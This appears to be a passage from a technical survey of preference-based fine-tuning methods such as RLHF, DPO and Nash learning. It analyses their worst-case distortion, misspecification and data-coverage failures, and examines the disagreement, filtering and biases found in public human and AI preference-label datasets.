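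Suppose the base model gives a and b equally often, and c so rarely that no policy within the KL limit can make it common. RLHF and DPO then shift almost all probability to b, even though a beats b 69% of the time and has about three times its average utility (0.187 against 0.063). At κ = 10, the same construction makes a's average utility about 220 times b's.

Unlike in the 60:40 example, the win rate against the base model also falls here, to about 41%, again because the pairs do not come from that model. For pairs that do come from it, the paper gives no exponential lower bound and leaves the true distortion as an open problem.

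With correlated pairs, the distortion of RLHF and DPO has no upper limit, even for a fixed κ. The paper shows this with a chain of responses in which each one narrowly beats the one before it but has lower average utility. The first response gives each of three equal groups a utility of 1/3. Each new response lowers the utility of the group that most liked the previous one to 0, and raises the utility of each other group by slightly less than half of that loss. At κ = 5, the first step gives utilities of 0, 0.488 and 0.488. The new response wins 50.9% of comparisons, although average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.325.

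If labellers almost always compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted scores rise from one response to the next, and RLHF selects the last response. The average utility of that response approaches 0 as the chain gets longer. According to the paper, Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, could have a similar problem because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

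Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no permitted opponent beats, has a distortion of exactly D. This holds for any base model, KL limit and source of pairs, including correlated pairs, provided that every pair sometimes occurs. To see why, write U(π) for the average utility of a policy. The shape of the logistic function implies that

W(π, π') − 1/2 ≤ (κ/4) U(π) − (σ(κ) − 1/2) U(π').

Let π be the Nash policy and π' the policy with the highest average utility within the KL limit. The Nash policy wins against π' at least half the time, so the left side of the inequality is at least 0. Rearranging gives U(π') ≤ D · U(π). The proof for the Borda rule uses both this inequality and its mirror image, so the bound there is D².

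The inequality also implies that any model that wins at least half of its comparisons against the base model has at least 1/D of the base model's average utility, or 39% at κ = 5. This applies to DPO trained on pairs from the base model, but it is a weak guarantee because people expect DPO to improve on the base model.

### How much weight the worst cases deserve

The bounds compare the guarantees of different methods when the population is unknown, so they don't show how the methods compare for typical populations. In the 60:40 example, Nash learning without a KL penalty would also always answer A, because A wins the majority of comparisons. Nash learning has no more information about strength of preference than DPO does, so its better guarantee comes from how it handles more than two responses and KL limits.

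The more popular of two responses can have the lower average utility only if the people who prefer the other one feel more strongly on average. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about questions that matter a great deal to a few people than about general differences in taste.

Distortion also depends on where zero utility is set, which cannot be inferred from labels. In the 60:40 example, we could give the majority utilities of 1 for A and 0.6 for B instead of 0.4 and 0. The choice probabilities would not change, and B would still be better by 0.16 on average. But the averages would be 0.60 for A and 0.76 for B, so the ratio would fall from 1.67 to 1.27. The exponential bound relies on such ratios between small utilities.

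The framework also assumes that a utility of 0.4 means the same for everyone, and that everyone chooses equally consistently for a given difference in utility. Labels alone don't show whether someone cares more or is just more consistent. If the 40% in the example answered more consistently but cared no more than the majority, A would be the better choice on average.

With these reservations, the bounds are moderate for plausible values of κ when there is no KL limit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* suggests a κ of about 4.6, at which people choose the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons. Nash learning is then guaranteed at least 43% of the best average utility, and RLHF and DPO with independent pairs are guaranteed at least 18%.

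### Richer representations

So far, each response's fitted score could be set independently of the others. A real score model computes features from the prompt and response, then turns them into a score, so responses with the same features get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how the choice of features affects the fit to pooled labels.

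They split the excess loss of a fitted score into two parts:

excess loss = E[KL(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ p̂)].

Here p̄ is the pooled preference probability, p̃ is its average over all pairs with the same features, and p̂ is the fitted prediction. The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, arises when the score does not fit even these averaged preferences.

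Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three responses, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3. If the features distinguish all three responses, there is no embedding loss, but no score can fit the cycle, so the excess loss is all agreement cost. If the features distinguish none of them, the averaged preferences are all one half and a constant score fits them perfectly, so the excess loss is all embedding loss. When the responses are equally common, the excess loss is 0.038 in both cases.

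They prove a lower bound for each part and show that, as the features become richer, the bound on the embedding loss falls while a bound on the agreement cost rises. They conclude that the richest representation can be worse than an intermediate one. But with unlimited data and a fully fitted score, richer features cannot increase the total loss, because any score that the coarser features allow is still available.

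Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the number of feature dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, probably because of how the scores were obtained. For DPO, they averaged the fixed policy's implied scores over responses with the same features, without refitting. For RLHF, they refitted by gradient descent, which may have stopped before reaching the minimum.

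Dong and colleagues also consider repeated rounds in which the current scores determine which responses appear in the next round's pairs. Neither part of the loss must fall between rounds, and the process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same score. They treat this as a failure, but it would also happen with a correct score once the policy gave only the best responses.

A higher agreement cost does not necessarily mean a lower win rate, as the earlier 0.9 cycle showed. Dong and colleagues measured only losses, so their results do not show whether coarser features would raise or lower the trained model's win rate.

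### Modelling the strength of preferences

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, change the DPO loss to allow for differences in how strongly people express their preferences. They replace the constant β in the loss by a random strength b > 0:

L = −E[log E_b[σ(b · h(y_w, y_l))]],

where h is again the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the base model. The strength has either a log-normal or a gamma distribution, whose parameters the method learns along with the policy. For the log-normal distribution, each update approximates the inner average with 16 random draws. For the gamma distribution, an exact formula exists, which the implementation approximates with a truncated series.

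This model covers only the milder kind of disagreement. The average over b is an increasing function of h, so MixDPO still assumes one score per response and learns only the shape of the link. It cannot represent people who rank the responses differently. In the 60:40 example, A wins 53% of comparisons, so MixDPO would favour A, just as DPO does. It also cannot give extra weight to the minority's strong preferences, because the records do not identify which labels came from the same person.

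MixDPO uses a different link function, so its fitted scores also may not rank responses by their Borda scores. The guarantee for pairs from the base model therefore may not hold for MixDPO.

Imai and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.2-1B, with three datasets. Two of these, PRISM and Community Alignment, contain questions about values and record information about the labellers. The third, Anthropic HH, covers helpfulness and harmlessness and served as a more uniform comparison. To measure overall performance, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare each trained model's responses to 425 test prompts with those of a model fine-tuned on the same data without preference training. This measure is therefore similar to a win rate against the base model.

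They report that MixDPO improved aggregate performance by 11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B. With 425 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two independent win rates is at most about 3.4 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a win-rate gain this large. However, they tried two distributions and three learning rates for the distribution's parameters, and picking the best of several versions tends to exaggerate the gain.

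MixDPO can also change how far the model moves from the base model. Halving every b and doubling every h leaves the loss unchanged, so a method that learns the distribution of b partly chooses its own regularisation strength. The DPO models used a fixed β of 0.1, so a higher win rate for MixDPO could come from a lower effective β instead of a better account of disagreement. Imai and colleagues included versions with a fixed distribution of b and a mean of about 0.1, which help to separate the two effects, but comparing models at equal KL divergence would separate them more directly.

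On PRISM, MixDPO gave Pythia-2.8B a larger average preference margin than DPO did, with equal weight given to each group defined by traits such as age and education. The preference margin is the log-probability of the response a person preferred minus that of the other response. The larger margin too could partly reflect a larger move from the base model, since margins tend to grow when a model fits the same preferences with a smaller β.

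## A correct score that the model cannot express or the data do not reveal

Even when every label follows the Bradley-Terry model with one shared score, a model trained with DPO can lose to its base model. The network may be too limited to represent the policy π_r, or the trained model may give responses that labellers never compared. Unlimited labels on the same pairs would not fix either problem.

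### Projecting the score onto a small policy class

Every policy gives each response an implicit score, equal to β times the log-ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the base model. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot represent most score functions.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the network cannot express the true score. DPO picks the implicit scores, among those the network can produce, whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compared it. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true score onto the scores the network can produce. The comparison counts therefore determine which errors remain after fitting,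 as they do when no score fits the preferences.

Their smallest example has one prompt and three responses, a, b and c, with true scores 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The base model has θ = 0, so it gives all three equally often. The implicit scores are βθ, −βθ and 0, so the model can score a or b above c, but not both. Matching the true score differences requires a different value of βθ for each pair: 1 for a and c, −2 for b and c, and −0.5 for a and b.

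Gopalan and colleagues tried two sets of counts. Their results correspond to β = 1, and we can use the Bradley-Terry model to convert them into win rates against the base model. AuxDPO is their corrected version of DPO.

| Method | Comparisons (a–b, b–c, a–c) | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | Expected score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 47.9% |
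| IPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 49.4% |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 53.4% |
| IPO | 10, 10, 10 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 50.7% |
| AuxDPO | either | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 54.1% |

When most comparisons are between a and c, DPO makes the best response, b, the least likely one, and both the expected score and the win rate fall. With five comparisons for each of the other pairs, DPO moves in the wrong direction once labellers compare a with c more than 18 times. The win rate does not fall far here, since it is at least 46.8% for every positive θ.

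Gopalan and colleagues stress that this happens even though the base model covers all the responses evenly. But a large sample of that model's responses would contain each pair equally often, so the unequal counts could not come from it. Such counts would come from a model that gives b only one time in 21.

### Pairs from the base model and a limited policy

Drawing the pairs from the base model guarantees a win rate of at least one half if the policy can take any form, but if the policy class is limited, the guarantee holds only when β is large enough.

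The policy class contains the base model, whose loss is log 2, so DPO's minimum loss is at most log 2. If the pairs are sampled from the base model, this implies that the covariance between log(π/π_ref) and the Borda score over the base model's responses is at least zero. The win rate, however, depends on the covariance between the Borda score and the ratio π/π_ref itself. For large β the ratio stays close to 1, where its logarithm is almost linear, so the win rate rises unless the fit leaves the policy unchanged. For small β the two covariances can have opposite signs, in which case the win rate falls.

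Suppose a policy can only make its answers longer or shorter. The base model gives short, medium and long answers with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and their true scores are 0, 2 and 0. The policy multiplies these probabilities by 1, t and t², then rescales them. Most comparisons of different answers are between short and medium ones, so DPO learns that longer is better and gives the three lengths implicit scores of 0, 0.60 and 1.19. It has the following win rates against the base model:

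| β | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52.4% | 51.6% | 43.7% | 33.3% |

With a small β, DPO shifts the policy past the medium answers to the long ones. RLHF with the true score and the same policy class would stop earlier, because it scores the answers the policy would actually give. RLHF's win rate approaches 52.5% as β goes to 0.

Gopalan and colleagues point out that RLHF with the true score never lowers the expected score, whatever the policy class, because the base model is one of the available policies and has a KL penalty of zero. Any policy that RLHF prefers must therefore have an expected score at least as high. But this argument does not cover the win rate.

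Suppose a model can give a plain answer, which scores 2, or make a joke, which scores 7 if it works and 0 if it falls flat. The base model gives plain answers 40% of the time, good jokes 20% and bad jokes 40%. The policy can change only how often it jokes. Jokes score 2.33 on average, so RLHF makes the policy joke more. As β goes to 0, the policy's expected score rises from 2.20 to 2.33 and its win rate falls to 46.4%. DPO with pairs from the base model makes the policy give more plain answers instead, so its expected score falls to 2.00 and its win rate rises to 55.4%. A lower expected score therefore does not by itself show that a DPO policy loses to its base model.

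### RLHF near the base model and AuxDPO

For large β, when the policy stays close to the base model, Gopalan and colleagues derive an approximate formula for RLHF's optimum:

θ* ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ E[r(y) ∇ log π_ref(y)], with y from π_ref.

Here θ₀ denotes the base model's parameters, and the gradient ∇ gives the effect of each parameter on the log-probability of y. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the distribution of responses changes when the parameters change. This is a step of the natural policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The average is over the base model's responses, so the comparison counts do not appear.

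Different scores can lead to the same RLHF step. In the three-response example, adding the same amount to the scores of a and b leaves the step unchanged, because raising θ makes a more likely and b less likely by equal amounts. AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset to each implicit score, but allows only offsets that would not change RLHF's step. With βθ = −0.5 and an offset of 1.5 for both a and b, the fitted scores equal the true scores of 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO therefore reaches the same policy whatever the comparison counts, as long as the compared pairs connect all three responses.

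How close that policy is to RLHF's optimum depends on how accurate the approximation is. At β = 1, the exact RLHF optimum has θ ≈ −1.0 and a win rate of 58.5%, compared with 54.1% for AuxDPO.

For language models, AuxDPO learns one offset for each response in the dataset, and a penalty discourages offsets that would alter RLHF's step. When the network has more parameters than the dataset has responses, as is usual, the penalty will typically be zero only if all the offsets are zero, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation avoids this by adding a small reward for large offsets, so AuxDPO's results may not come from the mechanism in the theory.

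Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one test they trained Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. If a correct answer again counts as a win over an incorrect one, the accuracies imply the following win rates against the base model, which answered 25.4% correctly:

| Training data | DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | AuxDPO accuracy | AuxDPO win rate |
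|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 50.8% | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6% | 60.6% | 52.0% | 63.3% |

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO did worse than the base model in five of the ten subjects reported separately, including history and law, while AuxDPO improved in all ten. In other tests, where only part of the network was trained, AuxDPO's advantage was significant when that part was the last layer or a small add-on to it. This fits the theory, although those tests measured whether the model gave the better response a higher probability, not its win rate.

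### Responses that nobody compared

Labels can identify the difference between two responses' scores only if a chain of comparisons connects the responses. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, we can add the same constant to the scores of both C and D without changing the fit. A response that appears in no pair can have any score.

The DPO loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of compared responses. If those probabilities all fall by the same factor, the loss stays the same and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data.

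For example, suppose the base model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Labellers compare only A and B, and prefer A 70% of the time. If they saw C, they would prefer A to it 98% of the time and B 95% of the time. At β = 1, DPO requires A to be 2.92 times as likely as B and leaves the probability of C open. All these policies have a loss of 0.611:

| Probability of C | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
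|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against base model | 58.0% | 53.1% | 50.1% | 33.0% | 13.0% |

The first column shows the policy that DPO would reach if labellers also compared C with the other responses. Without those comparisons, the policy depends on how the network generalises. If each response had its own parameter, gradient descent would lower C's probability slightly, to 0.09. In a real network, C may share wording with A and become more likely along with it.

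*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the population loss constrains a policy only on the compared pairs, and argues that a fixed dataset will rarely have enough coverage for the most capable models. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that, without sufficient coverage, a policy can fit the preferences in the data and still have a value of minus infinity on the objective that RLHF maximises. If scores are bounded, this value can only come from the KL penalty, which is infinite when the policy gives a response that the base model never gives. The proof therefore applies to that objective and not to the win rate, which would even rise if the new response were good.

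RLHF avoids the problem because it computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes a hybrid that fits the recorded labels with DPO and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh, unlabelled samples. In the example, the policy with the lowest KL divergence among those that fit the labels gives C a probability of 0.107 and has a win rate of 52.8%. The penalty stops C from becoming common but provides no evidence that C is bad.

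Coverage is not enough if the policy class is too small. A sufficient form of the coverage condition limits the ratio of any available policy's probability for a response to the base model's. Gopalan and colleagues note that their three-response example satisfies this condition with a limit of 3, and DPO still gets worse.

### Avoiding over-optimisation without knowing the source of the pairs

With finite data, coverage is a matter of degree, since a response that appears in only a few comparisons has an uncertain score. DPO does not account for this uncertainty, so it can favour a response whose score is high only by chance. Its outputs may get worse as the training loss improves, which researchers call over-optimisation.

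Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, distinguish two error bounds. The bound for DPO depends on how well the data cover every policy in the class. The bound for a "pessimistic" method, which marks down uncertain responses, depends only on how well the data cover the policy the method is compared with. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO needed either the distribution of the recorded responses or a reference model that the data covered well. Developers often have neither. For example, UltraFeedback includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities developers cannot obtain.

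Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into L separate parts and train one policy on each with a modified DPO loss. The modification adds a positive number inside σ, so a smaller score difference is enough to explain the same label.
2. Put the policies on a common scale, using their average log-ratios to the base model on recorded responses.
3. Give each response the lowest of its L rescaled probabilities, then normalise so that the probabilities sum to one.

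Nobody can compute the last sum for a language model, but sampling does not require it. PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the combined value divided by the probability of the response under that policy. It repeats this until it accepts a response. This takes more draws when the policies agree less.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose three policies fit the labels equally well but give C probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02. After rescaling, their values for A and B match, so the combined policy gives C a probability of 0.02 and has a win rate of 57%. This protection works only if at least one policy gives C a low probability. Policies that start from the same base model and learn from similar data could all give C too high a probability.

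The guarantee holds for a policy that sets the probability of each response separately, and it covers the expected score minus the KL penalty, not the win rate. In experiments, Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and good results on one with 34 billion.

### A benchmark that offline methods can reach

Minimising a DPO-style loss cannot in general reach the Nash equilibrium policy, which would otherwise be a natural target for error bounds. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) therefore uses a weaker benchmark for methods that train on a fixed dataset. This benchmark is a policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair separately, so it does not depend on how often each pair occurs. For DPO with Bradley-Terry labels, it is π_r.

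Their main theorem assumes that the policy class contains such a policy, which rules out the failures that Gopalan and colleagues describe. Another version of the theorem allows classes that contain it only approximately. The main theorem also assumes that the mean squared error of the implicit scores under the benchmark policy is at most a constant times their mean squared error under the data, so any error that matters under the benchmark also shows up in the data. No finite constant satisfies this bound in the example with A, B and C, because C never appears in the data but π_r sometimes gives it.

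Under these assumptions, the KL divergence between the benchmark and the trained policy is at most proportional to the square root of the excess loss. By Pinsker's inequality, the win rates of two policies against the base model differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between the policies. In the earlier example with poor, fair and good responses, π_r has a win rate of 63.2% at β = 1. K must therefore be below 0.035 for the bound to guarantee that a trained policy beats the base model.

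The bound also depends on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, unlike DPO's logistic loss. Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO did better than DPO in a small summarisation experiment, which is consistent with the bound.

### When RLHF and DPO come apart

In RLHF, either the score model or the policy may be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO by expected true score minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited data from the base model and perfect optimisation.

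| Can the score model express the true score? | Can the policy class express π_r? | Which method does better? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No, and both can express the same scores | Equal |
| No | No, and one can express more scores | Either |

In the second row, RLHF learns the correct score and finds the best available policy. Shi and colleagues show that DPO may not find that policy, even if it samples new pairs from the current policy during training. In the third row, an inaccurate score misleads RLHF, while DPO does not need a separate score model. When the score model and the policy are limited in the same way, DPO with new pairs can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

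These rankings do not hold for win rates. The joking model belongs in the second row, where RLHF does better by Shi and colleagues' measure. Yet RLHF loses to the base model, while DPO beats the base model.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the score model to be unable to express the correct score. A score model judges a finished response, whereas a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the policy has to reflect how good the possible continuations are and how likely the base model is to produce them, which can be complicated even if the score is simple.

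The same difference affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the first token's contribution to the score depends on only k of d features. A score model fitted to find such simple patterns has a squared error of at most about √(k log d / n) after n comparisons. DPO's target for the first token also includes the value of what may follow, which can depend on all d features, and DPO's squared error is at least about d/n.

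This advantage depends on the amount of data. Ignoring constants, with d = 1,000 and k = 5, the bounds are 0.08 for RLHF and 0.20 for DPO after 5,000 comparisons. After 100,000, they are 0.019 and 0.010, so the theorem no longer implies that RLHF is more accurate. In a simpler setting, where the score and the policy depend on the same features of whole responses, Shi and colleagues find no difference in the data required.

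Experiments on GPT-2 Large tested these predictions, using a harmlessness classifier as the true score. RLHF did better than DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and RLHF had the true score. DPO did better when the whole policy was trained but the score model was limited, and also when both were limited. These experiments used DPO with newly sampled pairs, so they don't directly test training on fixed records. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 recorded comparisons, score models learned the preferences more accurately than DPO did when data were scarce.

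## What recorded human and AI labels look like

Public preference datasets show only some of the violations described so far. Most contain two responses per prompt and one to five labels per pair, which is enough to measure disagreement but not to detect a cycle.

### Six public datasets

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs (HH, 2022) and OpenAssistant's rankings (2023) are among the earliest public collections of preference labels for general-purpose chatbots. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticises the quality of both. Crowd workers or volunteers did the labelling with few checks, and HH's responses came from a few models that are weak by later standards. UltraFeedback (2023) used GPT-4 for labelling instead of people.

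Newer datasets have several human labels per pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual labels for two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs, labelled by more than 6,400 people, including specialists in science, programming and particular languages.

| Dataset | Judge | Judgement | Ties | Labels per pair |
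|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Crowd workers | Choice of one response | None recorded | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Ratings of each response on four criteria | When ratings are equal | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | Rating of each response from 1 to 5 | When ratings are equal | 3–5 |
| MultiPref | People | Choice, marked as slight or significant | Allowed | 4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | People | Choice, with three levels of strength | No such option | 3–5 |

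(OpenAssistant is not in the table because its volunteers ranked several replies at once.)

The responses usually come from models other than the one a developer later trains. For HelpSteer3-Preference, two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. A developer who uses such data therefore cannot rely on the guarantee that applies to pairs drawn from the base model.

The two responses in a pair may not be independent either. HelpSteer3-Preference never pairs two responses from the same model, but with 17 models this creates little dependence. The dependence is stronger in Chatbot Arena, where strong models tend to be compared with other strong models. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two models in a comparison.

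### What each design can test

A Bradley-Terry score always exists when a prompt has only two responses. If labellers prefer the first with probability p, we can give it a score of log(p / (1 − p)) and the other a score of 0. Showing that no score exists requires at least three responses to the same prompt, with labels on all three pairs. HH, MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference compare only two responses per prompt, so they cannot show this for any given prompt.

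Rankings include more than two responses but cannot reveal a cycle. If a volunteer ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking also puts A above C, even if the volunteer would have picked C in a direct comparison with A. Ratings have the same limitation. In UltraFeedback, the response with the higher rating wins, so the labels always follow an order. The labels also contain no randomness once the ratings are fixed, which is the extreme case where DPO's loss has no finite minimum.

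*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) obtains cycles from UltraFeedback, but only by switching between the dataset's four criteria: instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. For example, response A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. A judge who changed criteria between comparisons could produce such a cycle, but we cannot infer from the constructed data how often judges do this.

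With only one label per pair, we cannot tell a weak preference from a mistake. Labels from several people give a rough estimate of the preference probability, but not the reason people differ. If three people choose A and one chooses B, the person who chose B may have different tastes or may have chosen carelessly. To find out which, we need the same people to judge the same pair more than once.

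Missing information about labellers can also make a dataset look more uniform than it is. Imai and colleagues treated HH as relatively uniform partly because it does not identify groups of labellers, but we cannot infer from this whether the labellers agreed.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how consistent people's preferences are. Ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

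If each choice is an independent draw with the same probability, people choose their usual favourite about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Judgements of "much better" favoured the same response on 73.9% of repeats and judgements of "slightly better" on 58.6%, which correspond to probabilities of 0.85 and 0.71. We would expect a difference in this direction if people are less consistent about close pairs. However, the percentages imply only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points. Some participants may also have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

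Human annotators often disagree. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging when annotators disagree about which response is better, unless all of them gave a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

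Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotator error. They read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, of which a pair could have several:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
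| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These causes are plausible, but the frequency of disagreement alone does not support the conclusion. Suppose four people share the same score and each picks the better response 80% of the time. They would then disagree on 59% of pairs, more than the 39% in MultiPref. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and MultiPref allows ties, but it shows that inconsistent choices could account for much of the disagreement. The hand coding doesn't establish the conclusion either, because it identifies differences between responses that could divide people but doesn't test whether each person would make the same choice again.

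The evidence of stable groups is clearer for moral questions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favoured sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured sparing law-abiding people and people with high-status jobs, such as doctors and executives. These are choices between people rather than between chatbot responses, so the proportions do not carry over to ordinary preference data.

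### Filtering and majority votes

Published agreement figures depend heavily on what data the collectors removed. Weighted Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 before filtering, while Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference after filtering.

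Better instructions and stricter recruitment may explain part of this gap. But Wang and colleagues also kept only the three labels for each pair that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. This filtering can inflate agreement. With five labels and two options, at least three labels always match, so keeping the closest three would give perfect agreement even if all five people tossed coins. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer3-Preference because it has six levels of preference and often fewer than five labels per pair.

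Another common step is to replace several labels with a majority vote. If three people each independently prefer y to y' with probability p, the majority prefers y with probability 3p² − 2p³, which turns 0.70 into 0.78. If labellers share a Bradley-Terry score, the majority's preference still depends on the difference in scores, but the relationship is no longer logistic. When people hold different views, voting understates the minority's share. If 60% of labellers always prefer y and 40% always prefer y', the majority labels split about 65:35 with three voters per pair and 68:32 with five.

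Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in models that predict preferences. They trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels from MultiPref and another on all the individual labels. On pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the average probability of the response each model scored higher was 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with individual labels. On pairs that most annotators called ties, the figures were 0.66 and 0.58.

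The recorded strength of a preference also depends on who manages the labelling. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators most often chose "better", the middle level of strength. Annotators from the company Translated, which handled the languages other than English, gave milder judgements that clustered around zero once averaged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the prompts were easier. Each annotator gave at least about 19 labels on average, so personal habits also affect many labels. This casts doubt on the assumption that labels are independent.

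### Length, order and authorship

A preference for longer responses is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, because a response's score can increase with its length. It becomes a problem if people differ in how much detail they want, or if length leads them to choose responses they would reject on reflection.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines how presentation relates to votes on Compar:IA, a French site where users compare chatbots. It fits a Bradley-Terry model with one score per chatbot, then adds terms for differences between the two responses in features such as length and formatting. Each score then measures how much users prefer a chatbot after accounting for these features. But longer answers may also be more complete, so this regression cannot fully separate length from quality. To measure the effect of length directly, people would need to compare versions of the same response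 that differ only in length, and the six datasets above were not designed for this.

Response length affects language-model judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared a ranking of 20 models on AlpacaEval with one based on human votes. Correcting the AlpacaEval results for length raised the rank correlation from 0.81 to 0.95. The human ranking also included a correction for style, which may explain part of the improvement.

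Human labels in HelpSteer3-Preference show little effect of presentation order. On a scale from −3 to 3, where negative numbers favour the response shown first, the average was −0.003. For programming tasks it was −0.128, more than six standard errors from zero but small compared with the standard deviation of 1.92. Wang and colleagues note that some models may have appeared more often in one position, which could produce the same result. Opposite habits could also cancel out in the average and go undetected.

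Response order can matter much more for language models. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three models' responses to each prompt in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. On more than 96% of prompts, reversing the order changed the winner of at least one of the three comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent. OpenAI released both judges in 2023, so these figures may not describe current models.

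Randomising the order removes most of the harm. Suppose the first position adds a constant a to a response's score. With each order used half the time, the preference probability for a score difference d is

(σ(d + a) + σ(d − a)) / 2.

The probability still increases with d, so a single score explains the labels. For d = 1 and a = 1, the probability is 0.69, compared with 0.73 without an order effect. But if a stronger model's responses always came first, the labels would make its advantage look larger than it is.

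A judge may also favour responses from particular models. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to answer similarly. Since UltraFeedback includes GPT-4's responses, this bias could cause labelling errors that depend on the response, which are more harmful than uniform flips.

### Cycles among people

The human datasets described here cannot show how often people's preferences between chatbot responses form cycles. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a suitable test, in which each annotator compares all three pairs among three items and the answers are checked for contradictions. It notes that this test assumes annotators apply the same criteria throughout. Even this test would not measure preference probabilities, because a person who chooses partly at random will sometimes produce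 a cycle by chance.

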